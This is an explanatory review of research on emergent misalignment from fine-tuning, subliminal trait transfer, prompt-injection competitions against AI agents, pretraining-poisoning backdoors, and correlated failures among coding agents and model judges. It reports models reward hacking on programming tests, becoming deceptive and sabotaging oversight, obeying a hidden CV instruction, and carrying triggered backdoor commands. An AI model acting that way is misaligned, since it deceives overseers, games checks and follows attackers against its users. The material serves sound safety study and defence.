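Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close each test question was to the average training example in the original model's internal representation. Fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general misalignment direction that carried over between differently fine-tuned models. Closeness predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it does not by itself explain why training on flawed code leads to talk of murder. The persona account explains this better, but Li and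 colleagues' measure is more useful for choosing test questions.

### Good examples hide some of the damage

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect with little further training. They took the GPT-4o version trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 gradient steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. (That makes 140 examples, although the study's text gives 120 and its summary table 200.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5%. On a wider range of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

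Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can look more complete than they are. They asked the standard test questions with and without a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python text. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for harmful behaviour that appears only with the cue.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers, standard test | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
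| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The 0.41% figure is about ten answers out of 2,400, so good examples given afterwards removed nearly all of the misalignment, whereas mixing them in from the start mostly hid it. The last row also weakens the original teaching control, since GPT-4.1 became misaligned when the test questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, though GPT-4o barely did, at 0.3%.

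An ordinary subject can act as the cue for harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model then gave harmful answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip, so a developer who tested only the road trip messages would have missed the problem.

### Cheating on programming tests

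A developer may accidentally teach a commercial model to cheat through reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the way software computes it. For example, a model may trick a programming test instead of solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to do this in the kind of training environments the company uses became misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study also found that misalignment remained in some contexts after later training on good conversations, and that telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable greatly reduced the spread. Researchers call the second measure inoculation prompting.

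*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to its level in the models that had not hacked. Training the models beforehand on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour instilled that belief but did not prevent misalignment from spreading.

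The extent of the spread varies. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Inoculation can leave conditional misalignment behind. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions when the prompt asked for them. When the same prompt accompanied unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were harmful if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, which may be one reason inoculation worked well for Anthropic.

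### Which models are susceptible

Betley told El País that more capable models generalise better and that emergent misalignment is the dark side of this ability. A larger comparison found no such simple pattern. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested all 104 results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to toxic language. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. Their measure compares a model's rate of misbehaviour before (r) and after (r′) fine-tuning:

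susceptibility = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 76% is 16 of a possible 40 percentage points, so it scores 0.4. The scores, averaged over datasets and behaviours, ranged from almost 0 to more than 0.5.

| Model | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
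| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size (the number at the end of each name, in billions of parameters) doesn't predict the order. The two newest models are at the bottom, but they aren't necessarily safer. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, and in Qwen3.8-27B the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have had less effect. Ministral, at the top, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment could be ordinary mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

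The results also depend on the test. On eight of Betley and colleagues' questions, the open models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers, but the same models showed more discrimination on the longer test. Across all the datasets, the short test gave a good estimate of overall misalignment but often missed which behaviours had changed, especially deception.

### Traits in lists of numbers

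All of these datasets contain something a careful reader could object to, even if only a subtle error, but subliminal learning needs no bad examples. Cloud and colleagues started with a teacher, a model with some trait, such as a love of cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with open models and describe it in detail in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell the teacher in its prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers then train a student, a fresh copy of the model without the prompt about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

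In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can also pick up violent tendencies this way, from data with no references to violence.

A developer could therefore inspect every training example, find only numbers, and still end up with a changed model. Developers often train models on other models' outputs. In distillation, companies make small, cheap models by training them to imitate large ones. Agent-World's training also began with imitation of a stronger model.

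### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why imitation can transfer a trait unrelated to the imitated outputs. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change d to its weights. The Jacobian J is a table of how a small change in each weight affects each output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about Jd.

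The student trains to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, its first gradient step s is

s = η JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this step by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. It moves the student toward the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those prompts.

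The trait comes along for the same reason. Suppose the teacher acquired its love of owls in one small gradient step on a loss L, the error in predicting texts that praise owls. Then d = −a∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of that loss and a is a positive number. The student's step changes the same loss by about

∇L · s = −(η/a) ‖Jd‖²

This is zero or negative, so the student gets better at predicting praise of owls, or at least no worse, without having seen any.

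A network with two weights shows why. Its number output is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for owls depends on w₁ alone. Suppose w₁ rises by 0.1 in the teacher, which also raises the teacher's number output by 0.1. The student trains only on that number output. Both weights affect it equally, so with a learning rate of η = 0.5 the gradient step raises each of the student's weights by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's number output exactly and has acquired half of the teacher's change in w₁.

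If the student starts from different weights, its step depends on its own Jacobian, while the difference in outputs depends on the teacher's Jacobian. The product of the step with d is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

The theorem covers one small step from the shared starting point. If J stayed constant, further small steps would keep the direction of the student's total movement within 90 degrees of the teacher's, but in a real network J changes as the weights do. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect. Adam, a common training method, adjusts the step separately for each weight, which can reverse the sign of the effect. Students also usually train on samples from the teacher's outputs, often filtered, instead of the exact probabilities.

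Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over a longer run of about 300 steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.28% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

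About 78% of imitation steps also reduced the error on digits, so the one-step guarantee did not always hold later in training. The average overlap was tiny, but it accumulated over training. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small image network, but language models are much larger, and the sampled numbers give the student less information about the teacher.

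### Students from other models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, which suggested that transfer required shared initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small open models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. They counted a student as showing transfer if it gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any comparable student trained on neutral numbers did.

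| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

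All of these rates are well above chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but it matters a great deal for the size of the effect. The top row applies to agents built on a shared model, because they have the same pretrained weights. The medians leave out the students that showed no transfer, so the typical effect across different models is even smaller. In the OLMo family, the same pretraining data mattered at least as much as the same initial weights.

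Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia seems to be a simple preference for certain numbers, which explains why a word-based filter misses it.

Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, because in their tests it peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, since removing the standard prompt used in training reduced one student's mentions of wolves from 50.4% of answers to 12.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer a trait and that Adam was needed. Tang and colleagues did get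 transfer with plain gradient descent and with all weights trained, but their model had only 160 million parameters, and transfer required a much higher learning rate.

The derivation above doesn't depend on LoRA, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably too strong. Their results on prompts still matter, because a test with the wrong prompt would have missed most of the effect. Since LoRA is the usual way to adapt a shared model, even an effect limited to LoRA would reach many agents.

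### Retesting an adapted model

A safety test of the original model does not cover the models that developers make from it. Even small weight changes can change what a model does, since GEN-1.5 learned new tasks from changes of less than 0.15%. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The experiments suggest that an airline that fine-tunes a model on customer complaints, for example, should ask the original and fine-tuned versions the same questions, about both air travel and unrelated subjects. It should repeat the questions in the format of its training examples and with the prompt the agent will use at work. If another model wrote the examples, the airline should find out whether that model came from the same weights as the one being fine-tuned, and test it for unwanted traits too. The original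 model's results against attacks that work on many agents may also not hold for the fine-tuned version.

Most of these experiments graded written answers, so they don't show how often a misaligned agent would do something harmful with its tools. The agent's harness might also stop a harmful action. An agent therefore needs testing in its own harness, with access to realistic copies of the systems it will use.

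### The European threshold

The European Union's rules for model providers will rarely prompt such a test. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold serves as a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the underlying question is whether the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

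If the model stays the same size, a third of the computation means roughly a third of the training tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so a modifier would need about 100 billion to cross the threshold. If each insecure program and its request took 500 tokens, the 6,000 examples would total 3 million tokens, or 0.003% of the threshold. Crossing it would take about 200 million examples.

When the original computation is unknown, a fixed figure can replace it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Betley and colleagues also made misaligned, this gives

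6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower fixed threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is nearly 60,000 times as high. It is about 800,000 times as high as the estimate for the number lists, which assumes 100 tokens per list and a student with 7 billion parameters. These estimates are rough, but the threshold would still be far higher even if they were off by a factor of 100.

The Commission had a practical reason to set the threshold high, because otherwise every small firm that fine-tuned a model would take on a provider's duties. Above the threshold, those duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and they cover only the modification. But a company that modifies a systemic-risk model to that extent must meet all the obligations for such models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when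 the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result always counts as the same model, however much computation the provider uses. If OpenAI itself had fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 6,000 insecure programs, the original and fine-tuned versions would have counted as one model, even though the original gave harmful answers to 0% of the test questions and the fine-tuned version to 20%.

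## A public attack competition against 22 AI agents

Someone who cannot fine-tune an agent may still be able to redirect it through prompt injection, that is, by placing text in its input that makes it follow someone other than its user or operator.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter uses an agent to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the agent to approve them for an interview. The recruiter doesn't see the sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may approve the applicant.

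The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens in the prompt. Programmers can prevent a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give it less authority, but this only makes a wrong response less likely. They also cannot train an agent to ignore everything it reads, because it has to act on new information, just as the agent that rebooked the dentist appointment chose Thursday at three because a web page listed that opening.

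### 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes on a website run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of the 22 agents ran on a different language model, and the models came from eight companies. The participants didn't know which model each agent used.

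The 44 scenarios gave the agents simulated tools and explicit rules. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for instance, could look up patients but had to keep their records from other patients. In a direct attack, the participant chatted with the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the participant put text in something the agent read, such as a listing of local events.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these (about 3.4%) led an agent to break its rules. The paper's abstract gives the number as over 60,000. The rates in the table are higher because Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, which can apparently contain several attempts.

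| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since each scenario that the paper prints in full calls for only one kind of attack.

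Software judged each entry first. In some scenarios a program checked which tools the agent had used, in others three language models voted on the conversation, and some scenarios used both. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Some invalid entries were accepted, so the figure of 62,000 is probably somewhat too high. For example, one participant received credit for making an agent speak French, which the agent's rules forbade, although the agent had only repeated the word "week-end".

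The main finding, that nearly every model failed in nearly every scenario, does not depend on those errors. Zou and colleagues later applied a stricter judge and kept 4,700 successful attacks, with at most five for each pair of model and scenario. At least 940 of the 968 pairs must therefore have had an attack that the stricter judge counted as successful.

### Which attacks carry over

The researchers tried these 4,700 attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so every attack that succeeded against them had transferred from another model.

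A successor competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measured transfer more precisely. It tested 13 newer models in 41 scenarios. Only indirect attacks counted, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final answer also had to show the user no sign of the attack. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

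Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks repeated on the same Claude or GPT model they had originally beaten worked at least half the time, so the Opus attacks worked on other models about as often as attacks usually work when repeated on the same model. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Participants could reuse attacks from one model on another, which may inflate these figures.

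Part of the weakness is common to all such models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The nine models come from several companies and do not share weights, so the cause must be something more general, such as the way developers train models to follow instructions.

Related models also share weaknesses of their own. In the 2025 competition, attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This does not prove that the models inherited the weakness through their weights, because a company may use similar data and methods for all its models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Prompts for getting past safety training worked better on fine-tuned versions of an openly released model when they were developed on that model than when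 they were developed on unrelated models.

The most relevant result for agents with the same weights but different owners is that an attack can transfer between tasks. Zou and colleagues describe one attack that could be reused by inserting a new request for each scenario. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, even though the agents in those scenarios had different tools and instructions, as an airline's agent and a clinic's would. This was one of the most widely effective attacks in the competition, so a typical attack would work in fewer scenarios.

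Larger and more capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-4.5 is roughly ten times as large as GPT-4o, but Zou and colleagues found no comparable gain in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on graduate-level science questions and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance. With only 13 models, the data are consistent with correlations from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a fairly strong relationship is also possible. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. But attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability.

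### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to alter the shared weights by publishing text that developers later collect for pretraining. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text it takes to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large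 models harder to poison.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

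A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a developer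 could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The high success rates came with about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, some 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. At the lowest dose, about 500,000 tokens, which is similar to the amount in the earlier study, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. A small dose can evidently have an effect that survives clean training, but this does not mean that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Success rose with model size in these tests, but all three models are tiny by commercial standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

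### A defence in the shared weights

When a developer trains a shared model to resist prompt injection, every agent that moves to the new version gains that resistance, which has improved considerably. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it had stopped using the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

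Anthropic made these measurements itself, using a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to Opus 5. Its rivals have published few comparable figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published only one score on known attacks for GPT-5.5 and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.

Anthropic also used attacks that people or software had refined against its models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' private reasoning switched on. "Auto mode" is a set of safeguards in the harness.

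| Model | Coding | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 3.70% | 0% |

Mythos 5 resisted nearly all the coding attacks, but almost a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it. Sonnet 5 resisted the browser attacks well, so they were not too strong for every model. A defence in a model's weights may therefore protect a coding agent much better than one that browses the web.

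### What the harness can block

Auto mode inspects the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and it blocks tool calls that look dangerous. With both protections on, none of 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this result alongside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

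It is too early to call the problem solved. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%, even if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat lists a browser test with the same number of environments for Opus 4.8 in May, so the attackers had probably not refined these attacks against Opus 5. In the coding tests, the part of the safeguards that inspects tool results cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but made almost no difference for Mythos 5.

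David C recommends relying more on fixed limits in ordinary software, which hold whatever the model outputs. One such limit is that an agent reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. While the recruiter's agent reads a CV, the harness would give it no tool for sending invitations or opening other applicants' files. A sentence hidden in the CV then couldn't trigger either action, even if the model had a backdoor.

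Fixed limits can't stop an agent from misusing an action its job requires. The recruiter's agent has to produce a score, so the hidden sentence can still raise it. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around such actions. In one, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The harness has to permit marking messages as read, and a user who sees only the summary has no reason to object. If many employers score applications with the same model, one hidden sentence could work on all of them. Each employer would need someone to check a sample of the scores against the CVs.

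## Forty-eight programs by coding agents: do their failures coincide?

Agents that share a model can also fail together without being attacked, by making the same mistake. A common-mode failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail on the same input. It does the most harm where the systems were installed to correct each other.

N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, depends on such corrections. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the majority's answer is used. One team's mistake is harmless as long as the other teams don't repeat it. Hiring several teams is expensive. Coding agents can produce dozens of versions cheaply, using different models, harnesses and programming languages, but the method still works only if the versions' mistakes differ.

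### From students to coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program without communicating. The program uses radar points to decide whether to launch a missile, based on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Every version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

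In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. The agents received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers, but no hint about which algorithm to use.

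Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. On the million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Another 20 failed on between 10 and 1,000 inputs, and one failed on 10,469.

If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and the failures are independent, then

P(no program fails) = Π (1 − pᵢ)

P(exactly one fails) = Σ pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ), where the product covers all the other programs

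P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, the chances that none, exactly one, or at least two fail on a given input are 72.9%, 24.3% and 2.8%. For the 48 programs, the same assumption of independence predicts that two or more should fail together on 115.36 of the million inputs. They failed together on 429, which is 3.7 times the prediction and 29 standard deviations above it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a second repetition of the experiment, from 2026, that also found substantial common-mode failure.

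### One mistake in 18 programs

Ron and colleagues also counted coincident failures separately for each language and found 419 each in Python, Rust and Pascal. These are evidently the same inputs. The published counts fit together exactly if 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two others both fail on 10 other inputs, and the last faulty program shares no failures with the others.

The 419 failures come from calculating the wrong circle. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), while the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the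 points fit, but the faulty programs answer that they don't.

Ron and colleagues write that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The circle condition is difficult but not ambiguous. They do identify a real ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles. A program can compare an angle with a threshold slightly below 180 degrees, or compare the rest of the full circle with a threshold slightly above 180. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the prescribed comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so they can give different answers close to the threshold. This ambiguity caused errors in programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro and probably explains the 10 shared failures.

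Geometry caused many of the mistakes that human programmers shared in 1986, and a 1995 review by Bishop named ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of common-mode failures among human programmers. So the agents' mistake doesn't have to come from anything peculiar to language models.

The figure of 29 standard deviations therefore overstates the evidence. Testing on a million inputs shows precisely how often the circle mistake causes a failure, but it is still one mistake. A specification with no such trap, or with five, could give a very different ratio.

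### Changing the agent or the language

Ron and colleagues compared all pairs of programs to find out whether a different agent or language led to different failures. The table includes only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Pairs of programs | Number | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |
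| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Changing either one helped only a little. Codex was an exception, though the table doesn't show it. None of its 11 accepted programs ever failed. If the 21 faulty programs had been spread at random over all 48, the chance of Codex having none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The real odds are less extreme, because programs that one model writes in three languages are hardly independent, but the choice of model or harness still seems to have mattered.

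The experiment cannot show how much of the overlap comes from shared weights. Each combination of harness, model and language ran only once, so nobody knows how often the same model would repeat the circle mistake.

### What a vote of three can correct

The 48 programs failed on 387 inputs per million on average. If three programs have this failure rate and fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about

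3p² = 3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.45 per million

Ron and colleagues calculated the majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The groups averaged 131 failures per million, almost 300 times the prediction. Using each program's own failure rate instead of the average lowers the prediction to about 0.3 per million, which widens the gap.

Voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds, and 11,844 of the groups (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst program failed on 10,469.

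The circle mistake explains nearly all of the remaining failures. If at least two members of a group have it, they outvote the third on all 419 inputs. This is the case for 5,406 groups. Another 46 groups contain both of the programs that share 10 failures. The average is then

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 ≈ 131

which matches the published figure.

Much of the benefit came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 56% of all failures. Without it, single programs would average 173 failures and groups of three 123, so voting would have removed less than a third of the failures. Longer acceptance testing would have been a simpler way to catch that program. It fails on about 1% of inputs, so it had a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests but would have had only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing 1,000.

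### The same wrong answers

Programs for one missile specification are a narrow test, but multiple-choice exams allow a much broader comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The newest models named in the paper came out in 2024.

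When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Pairs of more accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects them.

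Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they agree on 90.5%, which is halfway from 81% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Among models from different developers, similarity rose with accuracy.

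Shared failures are a problem when one model grades another, because a judge without an answer key tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges, which date from 2024, gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy.

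*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) extended the comparison to forecasting. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and a Claude Sonnet model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions that had since been settled. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.77 across pairs, and Spiro concludes that the three work almost like a single forecaster.

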